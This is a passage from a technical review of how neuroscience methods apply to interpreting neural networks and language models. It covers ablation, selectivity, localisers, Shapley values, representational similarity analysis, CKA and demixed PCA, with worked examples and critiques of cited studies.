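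The decline within each pass may simply reflect estimation bias, because transfer entropy estimated from a short series tends to be too high. For two unrelated binary signals and one lag, the average estimate is about 1/N nats for N time points (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits), so it falls as the series gets longer. If each estimate used all the examples seen so far in the pass, as the description suggests for the smaller networks, some decline would appear even without any transfer. Repeating the analysis with one layer's sequence shuffled would show how large that decline is.

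*MLP Can Be A Good Transformer Learner* (2024) also uses the term "transfer entropy", but for how much the entropy of a transformer's final layer changes when an attention layer is masked. It uses this measure to decide which attention layers to remove. Because masking is an intervention, the results are not evidence for the observational measure of the same name.

### A "synergistic core" in language models

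A brief search found no study that applied a Granger test inside a language model and then checked the result by intervention. The closest, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026), applied a decomposition over time to models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. It treated each generated token as a time step and recorded the length of every attention head's output vector at each of 100 tokens. In the DeepSeek model, it used experts, which are alternative MLP blocks that the model selects between, instead of attention heads.

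For each pair of heads, they calculated how much information the pair's current activity provides about both heads' activity at the next token. They split this information into 16 parts and used two. One measures synergy that persists as synergy from one token to the next, and the other measures redundancy that persists as redundancy. Neither gives the direction of influence between the heads. They averaged each head's values over all its pairs and ranked the heads from most redundant to most synergistic.

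In every model, synergy was highest in the middle layers and redundancy was highest in the early and late ones. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues compare this with the human brain, where earlier work using the same approach found more redundancy in sensory and motor regions and more synergy in regions associated with complex thought. In Pythia-1B, which has published training snapshots, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

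They tested the ranking in three ways:

| Intervention | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off heads or experts, most synergistic first | Random order, five runs | Synergistic order changed the model's next-token probabilities more |
| Add noise to the 25% most synergistic heads | Redundant heads, random heads | Accuracy on maths problems fell most with noise in synergistic heads and least with noise in redundant ones |
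| Train only the 50% most synergistic heads | Redundant half, random half | Reinforcement learning improved maths accuracy most in the synergistic half, but supervised training showed no difference |

In the first test, they gave the damaged model the text that the intact model had written, so that one changed word couldn't alter everything after it. The training experiment used only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with five runs per condition. With reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers, the synergistic half outperformed the random half by 1.4 standard deviations and the redundant half by 5.0.

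These checks are much better than those in most studies of functional networks, but they leave open whether synergy is the reason. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, whereas the random heads come from the whole model. Damaging many heads in neighbouring layers might do more harm whether or not they are synergistic, and the middle layers might be a better place to train. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would settle this, but the paper doesn't describe one. The measure also misses much of what a head does, because a head can switch from passing on one word to passing on another without changing the length of its output vector. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification. They also use Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy, and it would be worth checking whether another definition gives a similar ranking.

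*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) goes further and calls the core causally necessary for abilities that require combining information. To support that claim, damage to the core would have to impair those abilities while sparing simpler ones. The noise experiment used only a maths benchmark, and the other ablation averaged the change over prompts ranging from correcting grammar to writing stories. The paper also notes that decomposing the information among all units at once is intractable, so the analysis was limited to pairs. The results therefore identify heads that matter more than average, but they don't show what those heads combine or how.

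### Why infer an influence that can be tested directly?

Anyone with a model's weights can change an activation and observe the effect, so they may have little need to infer influence from predictions. Activation patching, one such intervention, avoids most of the problems that Granger causality has with trained networks, including false links from shared inputs. Interventions in a brain are difficult and may be irreversible, and the number of possible combinations is enormous, so Venkatesh and colleagues recommend measuring information flow first to narrow down the candidates. That argument is weaker for an artificial network, which researchers can copy and restore at will.

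The main argument for observing a network before patching it is that observation takes less computation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, notes that patching needs another run of the model for every measurement. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 units in each of its 32 MLP layers, so patching each unit separately at one token of one prompt would take 458,752 runs, and patching every possible pair would take about 100 billion. Observational methods can make any number of comparisons using a single set of recordings.

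However, those comparisons also require computation, because there are just as many pairs to analyse and conditioning on other units makes each analysis larger. The flow measure of Venkatesh and colleagues requires checking every subset of the other units in a layer, which means four subsets for a layer of three units but more than 500 million for a layer of 30. Their smallest network had 15 connections, so removing each in turn was easy, but training and analysing 100 such networks took more than 11 hours with their main estimator. With a cruder estimator based on correlations, the information-flow and pruning analyses took under two minutes.

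Observational measures also have a strong competitor in attribution patching, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a quick way to find candidates for exact patching to check. The method approximates the effect of replacing an activation a with a value a* from another run:

effect ≈ (a* − a) × ∂M/∂a

M is the quantity of interest, such as the model's preference for the correct answer. Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives, give an estimate for every activation at once. The estimates can be poor if the replacement is large, because the derivative describes only small changes. But a unit with no path to the output always gets an estimate of zero, however much information it carries. There is therefore little reason to prefer Granger causality for finding single components that affect the output.

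Researchers have already used other measures to observe a network before patching it. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) measures how similar each layer's activations are with and without a system prompt (standing instructions to a language model). It then replaces the activations of the five most changed layers with those from the run without the prompt, and separately does the same for the five least changed. A model passes the test if replacing the most changed layers alters its output more. This test is easy to pass because replacing activations with nearly identical ones can hardly have an effect. A harder test would compare layers that changed equally but that the observational measure ranked differently.

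In the position paper *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) accepts Granger causality as a source of hypotheses about influence but not as a way to identify mechanisms. So far, even its usefulness for generating hypotheses is unproven in large networks. Observational measures may be more useful where components back each other up. If two heads carry the same information, removing either one may have no effect, so patching one at a time could miss both. Researchers could use high redundancy to choose pairs of heads to remove together. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues calculate redundancy for every pair, but they chose heads to ablate by average rank, so they did not test whether heads in the most redundant pairs can substitute for each other.

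## Do a unit's responses, or the effects of removing it, show its function?

Neuroscientists classically work out what a brain cell or region does by recording which stimuli it responds to, and by observing what an animal or patient can no longer do without it. Both methods gave Jonas and Kording misleading results about what the microprocessor's transistors do. In a trained network, researchers can measure a unit's responses, then remove the unit and check whether the two results agree.

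For an image classifier, a tuning curve often shows a unit's average response to each class of image, and a selectivity index reduces the curve to one number. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted this one from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class it responds to most, and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for bedrooms and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the unit responds equally to every class, and a score of 1 means it responds to only one class.

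The index depends only on the ratio of the two means, so means of 0.03 and 0.01 also give 0.5. If activations can be negative, the score can fall outside the range of 0 to 1. Means of 1 and −0.5, for example, give a score of 3. The index therefore suits ReLU layers better than the MLP layers of most current language models. Morcos and colleagues also point out that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score, so they repeated their analyses with mutual information and got similar results.

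### Are selective units more important?

Morcos and colleagues removed units from three image classifiers by fixing their activations at zero, and checked whether losing a more selective unit did more damage. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so losing a more selective unit tended to do less damage.

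They also found that networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster than normal ones as more units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Networks that generalise well seem to depend less on any single unit. Lindsay treats such findings as a warning to neuroscientists, who for a long time could record only single cells and came to assume that strongly tuned cells were the important ones.

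Later work changed the interpretation of the 2018 result more than the result itself. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing a unit affected accuracy on each class separately. One unit in a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. These losses barely show in the overall figure because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

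In the network's last convolutional layer, removing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points for more than half of the units. Some of these drops could be due to chance, since the worst result among 365 classes will usually look bad. But in the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, the worst-hit classes matched what the units respond to, which chance would not explain. Removing a more selective unit did more damage to its worst-hit class but, as Morcos and colleagues had found, less damage overall.

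*Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) left open what predicts a unit's overall importance if selectivity doesn't. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the best predictor was the size of the unit's weights, which predicted both kinds of damage.

The effect of removing units also depends on whether they are removed singly or in groups. Zhou and colleagues removed the units that mattered most to one class, one after another. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28% after five units and more than 40% after ten, while removing random units had a negligible effect. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed that selective units matter little when removed singly, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed many units together. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that reliance on single-unit ablation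 may explain much of the conflict between studies.

Ablation also can't show whether a network needed selective units to learn its task, because the other units learned their weights while the removed unit was present. Researchers at Meta AI (2020) tested this by changing selectivity during training. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity, with one parameter to control its strength. Lindsay cites this line of work as evidence that strong selectivity can even be associated with worse performance. The method doesn't show what a particular unit does in a network that has already been trained.

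### What a double dissociation can establish

A patient with damage to region A might fail task 1 but perform normally on task 2. Region A may be specialised for task 1, or task 1 may just be harder, in which case damage almost anywhere would affect it first. If a second patient, with damage to region B, fails task 2 but performs normally on task 1, difficulty becomes a much less likely explanation, because task 1 can't be both harder and easier than task 2. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation and take it as evidence that the two tasks depend on at least partly separate processes.

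People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can lose much of their language and still do arithmetic, reason and understand what other people are thinking. This is one half of the pattern. The other half requires people who have lost one of those abilities but can still use language normally.

The bed and waterfall units in an image classifier form a rough double dissociation, since removing each one mainly harms different classes. This is good evidence that recognising bedrooms and recognising waterfalls depend on partly different units. It doesn't show that the network contains a bedroom module, because both units draw on the same early layers and the network still recognises many bedrooms without its bed unit.

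### Finding language units with a localiser

Neuroscientists find the language areas of a particular person's brain with a functional localiser, a short experiment that compares responses to two sets of stimuli. The person reads sentences and lists of non-words, and the researchers select the voxels that respond more strongly to the sentences. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) tried the same comparison on language models.

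They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded the residual stream after every layer and treated each entry at each layer as a unit, which gives 131,072 units in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. For each unit, they calculated a t-value, the difference between its mean responses to the two sets divided by the uncertainty of that difference:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

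Here m is the mean, s² the variance and n the number of stimuli in each set. The units with the highest values were the model's "language network". On new stimuli, these units responded much like the human language areas, most to sentences and less to scrambled words, grammatical nonsense and scrambled nonsense.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then ablated between 0.125% and 1% of the units in ten models. Most models still continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing a random 1% of their units, but produced gibberish after losing the top 1% of language units. Ablating the top 0.125%, or about 160 units in the Llama model, lowered scores on three language benchmarks by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for the same number of random units. Scores fell much more on judging grammar and sentiment than on some tests of inference.

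This is solid evidence that the contrast finds units that matter, but weaker evidence that they are specialised for language, because the random units were not matched to them in layer or typical activity. AlKhamissi and colleagues also say that ablating the language units leaves a model unable to understand its input, so it cannot do any task given in words. A person with aphasia can do sums written in digits or solve a visual puzzle, but a text-only model has no other way to receive the problem.

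### Mixed results for reasoning and theory of mind

The same study tried two other localisers from neuroscience. For reasoning, it compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. In people, this comparison identifies the multiple demand network, a set of regions that become more active as a task gets harder. For theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, it compared ten stories about a person who has a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. Both kinds of story require keeping track of a false representation, but only in the first kind is that representation a person's belief.

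If the reasoning units were specialised, ablating them should reduce performance most on difficult maths problems. This happened in three of ten models. Similarly, in four of ten models, ablating the theory-of-mind units reduced performance most on questions about false beliefs.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, followed this up with 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. They set the highest-ranked 1% of units, the lowest-ranked 1% or a random 1% to zero. Across the benchmarks, removing the highest-ranked units did not cause significantly more damage than the controls. On one set of maths problems, removing the lowest-ranked units did the most damage. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, removing units picked by the arithmetic localiser impaired performance more than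 removing the theory-of-mind units did, which is close to the opposite of a dissociation.

Removing the lowest-ranked units was harmful, perhaps because their values were strongly negative, as entries of the residual stream can be. If "lowest" meant most negative, setting these units to zero would have been a large change. A more basic weakness of the arithmetic contrast is that subtracting easy problems from hard ones removes whatever both require, so a unit that is essential for all addition may not stand out. Jamaa and colleagues recommend broader sets of stimuli, including multiplication, logic puzzles and memory tasks, and suggest looking at activations inside each layer.

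A comparison with random units also doesn't test whether ablating the units for one function leaves other functions intact, as a dissociation requires. For example, *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) ablated units identified as important for different parts of speech in Llama-3. The part-of-speech tag changed in 46.3% of cases for verbs and 59.2% for adjectives, compared with 4.5% and 4.1% after ablating random units. These figures show that the chosen units matter, but not whether ablating the verb units also affects adjectives.

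### Separate units for separate abilities?

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, come closest to a double dissociation in language models. They used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". They used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP unit contributed to the difference in answers, and kept the top 0.1% of units for each task. They then ablated each task's units and tested the model on every other task, giving 2,070 combinations in each of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

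| Domain of the ablated units | Average fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain | Average fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (maths, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Removing each domain's units mainly affected tasks in that domain, as a double dissociation requires. Without the language units, the models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned correctly, and without the physical reasoning units they drew wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. The units for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so they don't form separate regions like those in a brain.

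Tasks in one domain also tend to share vocabulary, which could make them use the same units. To check this, Han and colleagues controlled for prompt similarity and ran the analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meaning of social and physical words but can't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language separated from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another. The shared units could still partly reflect shared kinds of answer, such as numbers in arithmetic tasks. Testing the same arithmetic with different kinds of answer would help settle this.

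Attribution patching also gives a score of zero to any unit with the same activation for "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", even if the model can't add without it. Units that help to read any sentence, or to recognise that the task is addition, could therefore be missing from every list, which would make the domains look more separate than they are. Han and colleagues got similar results when they ablated the selected units by setting them to zero or to their mean, but these tests didn't include the units that the selection missed.

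This may explain why their results differ so much from those of AlKhamissi and colleagues, who found that models could do nothing without their language units. Sets of units with different functions can both be called "language units". Contrasting sentences with non-words can pick out units needed to understand any text, whereas contrasting "the key is" with "the keys are" picks out units that distinguish singular from plural, and a model can lose those and still follow a maths problem.

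Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems, since the models developed it without the brain's need to save energy. But the models are not fully independent of human brains, because they learn from text that people wrote. Some of the models' division between domains may come from how people write about those domains.

### Why removing one unit can mislead

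If either of two units is enough for a task, removing just one has no effect, so testing them one at a time makes both seem irrelevant. If the network needs both units, removing either one causes complete failure, so each seems responsible for the whole performance.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, avoids both errors by removing units in combinations. It starts with all the units removed, restores them one at a time in some order, and records how much performance improves when each unit returns. A unit's value is its average improvement over all possible orders:

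φᵢ = average over orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is the set of units restored before unit i, and v is the network's performance with only the listed units working.

| | Performance with neither | With unit 1 only | With unit 2 only | With both | Loss from removing one unit | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both units are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½ |

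In the first case, all the credit goes to whichever unit is restored first, and in the second, to whichever is restored last. Each unit is first in half of the orders and last in the other half, so in both cases each gets ½, and the two values add up to the full performance.

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compared single and multiple lesions in a small network that plays an arcade game. Lesioning one element at a time gave biased results, and lesioning several together revealed contributions that the single lesions had missed. The number of possible lesion combinations doubles with each added unit, so for larger networks researchers have to randomly sample the orders in which they lesion units, or treat groups of units as one.

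Shapley values don't distinguish the two cases in the table, even though the cases need different explanations. To tell a backup from a partner, a researcher still has to look at the combinations separately. Shapley values also average over networks with most of their units missing, whose behaviour may be a poor guide to how the intact network works.

Later layers can also compensate for a missing unit. Suppose unit A copies a nonnegative signal x, unit B in the next layer computes ReLU(x − A), and the network outputs A + B. Normally A equals x, so B is 0 and the output is x. If A is removed by setting it to 0, B becomes x and the output stays the same. Because B is 0 whenever A works, no recording of the intact network would reveal B's role as a backup. A researcher can measure A's direct contribution by removing A while holding B at its normal value of 0, which reduces the output to 0.

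The result of an ablation also depends on what value replaces the unit's activation. Zero is very unusual for an entry of the residual stream that is usually near 40, and the mean is closer to that entry's usual values. But Morcos and colleagues found that the mean did more damage than zero in their image classifiers, possibly because a selective ReLU unit outputs zero for most images. If a unit has an activation of 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest, its mean is 1. Setting it to 1 changes its activation for every image, while setting it to 0 changes it for only one in ten.

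Copying the activation from another input keeps the value realistic, but removes only what differs between the two inputs. If a unit detects that a prompt contains a question, replacing its activation with one from another question changes almost nothing. The choice of replacement therefore partly determines which function the ablation tests, so trying several replacements, as Han and colleagues did, gives more reliable evidence.

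### Removing a direction instead of a unit

If a network stores a feature as a pattern across many units, removing one unit leaves most of the pattern in place. A researcher can instead remove the feature's direction from the whole layer. If a is the vector of activations and d is a direction of length 1, the altered vector is

a′ = a − (a · d)d

The part of a that points along d disappears, whichever units carried it, and everything at right angles to d stays the same.

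*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) compares removing a unit with removing a direction in a language model with 125 million parameters. In this model, units that compute logical operations such as "A and not B" replace part of each MLP layer. One unit in the first layer distinguishes common function words and punctuation from content words. Removing it changed the model's loss, which measures its error in predicting the next token, by less than 0.001 nats. Removing the corresponding direction from the layer's output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. For a unit that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

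Removing whole blocks of logical units also pointed to redundancy. In most layers, removing one layer's block did little harm, but removing the blocks from all 12 layers together raised the loss by 5.16 nats, well above the sum of the separate effects, roughly 3.5 nats. Oskin concludes that a unit's activity can be good evidence that the network is using a feature, even if the network doesn't need that unit to produce the output.

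The ratios are harder to interpret. The random directions had the same length as the feature's direction, but activations may vary much less along them, and removing a direction does little harm if activations barely vary along it. A random direction with equally large activations would be a fairer comparison. The model is also small and has an unusual design, so the effect may be larger or smaller in standard language models.

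Features that respond selectively can also matter less than they seem to. Munigety (2026), *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 Small as it completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some features responded strongly when one particular name was the correct answer. Ablating such a feature reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.7 logits, from an average of about 3.7. More selective features tended to have smaller effects when removed (a correlation of −0.56).

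With 15 of these features ablated at once, the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly, which Munigety takes as evidence that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary. However, if each feature responds mainly to a different name, ablating all 15 removes only about one relevant feature per prompt. The right name would then still be well ahead after a loss of 0.7 logits, even if no other feature had compensated. Ablating several features for the same name would better test whether other features can compensate.

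## What can be learned by comparing patterns of activity?

A unit that responds to beds in one image classifier has no obvious counterpart in another classifier, let alone in a brain. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lets researchers compare such systems without matching their units, by measuring how much the patterns of activity for different inputs differ within each system and comparing those differences across systems. If a brain region produces similar patterns for a cat and a dog but a very different one for a car, researchers can check whether a layer of a classifier does the same.

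### From similarity judgements to activity patterns

The idea comes from psychologists, who had long asked people how similar pairs of items seem, treated the answers as distances, and drawn maps that place similar items close together. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes how neuroscientists later applied it to brain activity. The activity of each neuron, voxel or unit is one coordinate, so each input becomes a point in a high-dimensional space.

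Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, used 96 images, half of them of animate things. Their procedure shows how RSA works:

1. Record the response of a brain region, and of a model, to every image.
2. For each system, calculate the dissimilarity of every pair of images as 1 minus the correlation between the two activity patterns. Perfectly correlated patterns score 0, uncorrelated patterns 1 and opposite patterns 2. With 96 images, there are 4,560 pairs.
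3. Correlate one system's dissimilarities with the other's.

The second set of dissimilarities can also come from another layer, another species or people's judgements. In one study that Kriegeskorte and Kievit review, activity in a high-level visual region of the human brain separated animate from inanimate things and faces from bodies. People's judgements of the same images showed both distinctions and also separated human from nonhuman and man-made from natural.

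### Centred kernel alignment

Machine learning researchers often use a close relative of RSA, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be the activation matrices of two layers for the same inputs, after subtracting each unit's mean. The tables K = XᵀX and L = YᵀY then contain the dot product of every pair of inputs, which is a measure of their similarity. CKA is

Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²) = ‖XYᵀ‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

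where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. The left-hand form shows that CKA measures how closely the two similarity tables agree, and the right-hand form is quicker to compute if there are more inputs than units.

*How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) explains that reordering the units, rotating the whole space or multiplying every activation by the same number doesn't change CKA. Ignoring these changes makes sense because the next layer's weights could undo any of them. Those weights could also undo stretching a single direction tenfold, but CKA is sensitive to that change.

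Kornblith and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA, a measure for comparing networks, in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. If two networks have the same architecture but start from different random weights, a good measure should match each layer of one with the same layer of the other. According to *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), CKA did this reliably in the 2019 experiments, while several other measures failed. However, CKA needs a lot of data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that scores became stable at about 10,000 images, or 30,000 for a version that gives more weight to inputs that lie close together.

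### How a large signal hides a small one

Suppose a layer represents two yes-or-no properties, each along its own direction. The first property moves the activity by 10 and the second by 1. The squared distance between two inputs is 100 if they differ only in the first property, 1 if they differ only in the second, and 101 if they differ in both. The second property therefore has little effect on the distances, although a later unit with a suitable threshold can read out either property perfectly because the layer has no noise.

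Take four inputs that cover every combination of the two properties. The linear CKA between this layer and three others is:

| What the other layer represents | CKA |
|---|---|
| Only the first property | 0.99995 |
| Only the second property | 0.01 |
| Both properties, with the sizes swapped | 0.02 |

The layer in the last row provides exactly the same information as the original, but it scores far lower than a layer that lacks one of the properties.

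Trained networks develop such imbalances. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of ones. The networks learned to report both perfectly, even for new lists. In the last hidden layer, however, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, report. (In the worked example, the shares would be 99% and 1%.)

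Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first, but training the hard feature first only narrowed the gap. Rare features also accounted for less variance than common ones, and in transformers that output several features in sequence, earlier features tended to account for more. But some image classifiers represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. How strongly a network represents a feature therefore depends on details of training that may have little to do with how well it computes that feature.

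PCA ranks directions by variance, so it can miss weakly represented features too. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two components of a layer, the network's accuracy remained perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Keeping at least four components was necessary to raise accuracy on the hard feature above chance. They expect sparse autoencoders to neglect weakly represented features as well, because these are trained to minimise squared error.

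RSA was misleading in the way the worked example suggests. A network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained on only the easy feature, and very different from those trained on only the hard feature. Replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance gave similar results in the 2024 experiments.

### The same function with different distances

Even networks that computed only the hard feature did not look particularly similar to one another. One explanation is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. Take XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network might use a hidden unit for "at least one" and another for "not both", and answer yes if both units are active. A second network might use one unit for "only the first" and another for "only the second", and answer yes if either is active. Both are always right, but the squared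 distances between their hidden activations are:

| Pair of inputs | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 |

The correlation between the two columns of distances, counting all six pairs, is −1, the worst possible RSA score. The linear CKA is 0.2.

This affects how researchers judge models of the brain, because they often treat agreement between people's brains as the best score a model could achieve. Lampinen and colleagues object that people may compute some features in incompatible ways, in which case a model could reach that score without representing those features at all. In their experiments, networks trained on several hard features resembled networks trained on easier features of the same inputs more than they resembled each other.

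Distances can also vary for no functional reason. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four units that respond to angles, with preferred angles 90 degrees apart. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the difference between the input and the unit's preferred angle, or zero if the cosine is negative. If 0 and 90 degrees are preferred angles, inputs at those angles activate one unit each, and their dot product is 0. If all the preferred angles shift by 45 degrees, each input activates two units at 0.71, and the two inputs share one of these units. Their dot product is then 0.5, although a linear readout can recover the angle perfectly in both cases.

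Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth then trained 1,000 small networks to compress and rebuild images of a handwritten Japanese character at 180 rotations. The units' preferred angles ended up in different positions in different networks. The further apart these positions were in two networks, the lower their CKA (a correlation of −0.91). Position had no clear relation to how well a network rebuilt the images (a correlation of 0.03). The effect shrinks quickly if many units with equally broad tuning cover the circle. In the idealised example, the largest possible change in similarity falls from 0.5 with four units to about 0.004 with 40. A trained network with many units can still show a large effect, because in some runs groups of units came to prefer the same angle, which left the network with effectively only four.

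Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also cite Davari and colleagues (2023), among others, who deliberately changed a layer's similarity table while preserving what a particular readout could decode from the layer. Lindsay cites a similar finding that, in trained recurrent networks, distances varied for reasons unrelated to function while some features of the dynamics were more consistent.

### Different features with the same distances

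High scores can also mislead. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of an image classifier on ordinary photographs in ten categories. They trained other copies on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the category. These copies relied entirely on the pixel, and their accuracy was close to chance without it.

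For one copy, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels close together for categories that the ordinary network represented similarly. On photographs with the pixel, this copy's RSA score with the ordinary network was almost as high as that between two ordinary networks. Copies trained with pixels in unrelated positions scored much lower. The researchers call this a mimic effect because two systems that use different features end up with a similar pattern of distances.

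They next compared networks with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. A network that relied on a small patch matched the RSA score of a normally trained network, but again only if the patches were in suitable positions. In these two experiments, the researchers had copied the distances they wanted to reproduce. Their last experiment used only the hierarchy of the categories. For example, they placed the pixels for animate things near one another, and those for faces closer to each other than to those for bodies. This was enough for the network to match an ordinary network's score when compared with human brain scans.

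The macaques had seen the pictures without patches. Networks that relied on patches had low scores when they too were shown the unmodified pictures, so showing both systems the same images would have revealed this reliance. Natural confounds are harder to detect because they are present in the original pictures. Balloons and light bulbs, for example, are both glossy and have similar shapes. A system that responds only to gloss and one that responds only to shape could therefore both place them close together, and far from dogs. Dujmović and colleagues show that such confounds could produce high scores, but not that they produced any particular published result.

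Deliberately breaking confounds can show whether two networks that seem similar use different features. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, describes a study whose researchers generated images that one network represented in the same way as the originals. The survey reports that the network's similarity to a second one "dropped drastically" on these images, so the two used different features despite their original similarity score.

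### Separating task variables with demixed PCA

Ordinary PCA takes no account of what the researcher knows about the inputs. Demixed PCA uses that knowledge. It first splits each unit's average activity into parts that depend on different task variables. Suppose a unit in a digit classifier has these mean activations:

| | Clean image | Noisy image |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Digit 8 | 8 | 14 |

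The overall mean is 8. Changing the digit moves the activation 3 above or below the mean, and changing the noise moves it 2 above or below. The remaining difference of 1 depends on the combination of digit and noise. Squaring these numbers gives 9, 4 and 1, so the digit accounts for 64% of the variance, the noise for 29% and their interaction for 7%.

After making this split for every unit, the method looks for components that rebuild each part separately. If X is the activity and X_digit the part that depends on the digit, it minimises

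‖X_digit − F D X‖²

D converts the full activity into a few numbers, and F converts those numbers back into a pattern across the units. A readout that also responded to noise would increase the error, so the method tends to find directions along which activity varies only with the digit. It then repeats this for the other parts.

Demixed PCA finds separate components for each variable, so a strong signal doesn't keep it from finding a weak one. In the earlier example, it would find a direction for the second property, although that property would still account for only 1% of the variance. But the researcher has to specify the variables first, so the method can't reveal one that nobody has thought of.

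Lindsay's proposed experiment with noisy digits would test whether components found this way affect the network's output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann did a similar experiment without demixed PCA. For each feature, they took the difference between mean activity with and without the feature, then added or subtracted multiples of it. They could reverse the network's answer about the easy feature for every input without changing any answer about the hard one. They could also reverse the answers about the hard feature without affecting those about the easy one, unless the change in activity was extremely large. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change. The direction that PCA had ranked low therefore controlled one of the network's two outputs.

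### Separating inputs alike and computing alike

Kriegeskorte and Kievit argue that distances matter because later stages can easily group items that lie close together and ignore the differences between them. Experiments by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann partly support this. They trained new classifiers on a network's activity in cases where both features predicted the correct label well, and the classifiers relied mostly on the one the network represented strongly. Distances can therefore help predict what a system will learn next, even when they are a poor guide to what it can already do.

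*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) defends RSA on different grounds. If a researcher first rescales the activity so that noise is equally strong in every direction, the full set of distances captures the information available to any linear readout. This is a good argument for brains, where a signal of 1 with noise of 0.1 is as easy to read as a signal of 10 with noise of 1, and rescaling makes them equal. Most artificial networks have no noise, so nothing in the network determines the right scale. A researcher could add noise, but the choice of noise would then largely determine the result.

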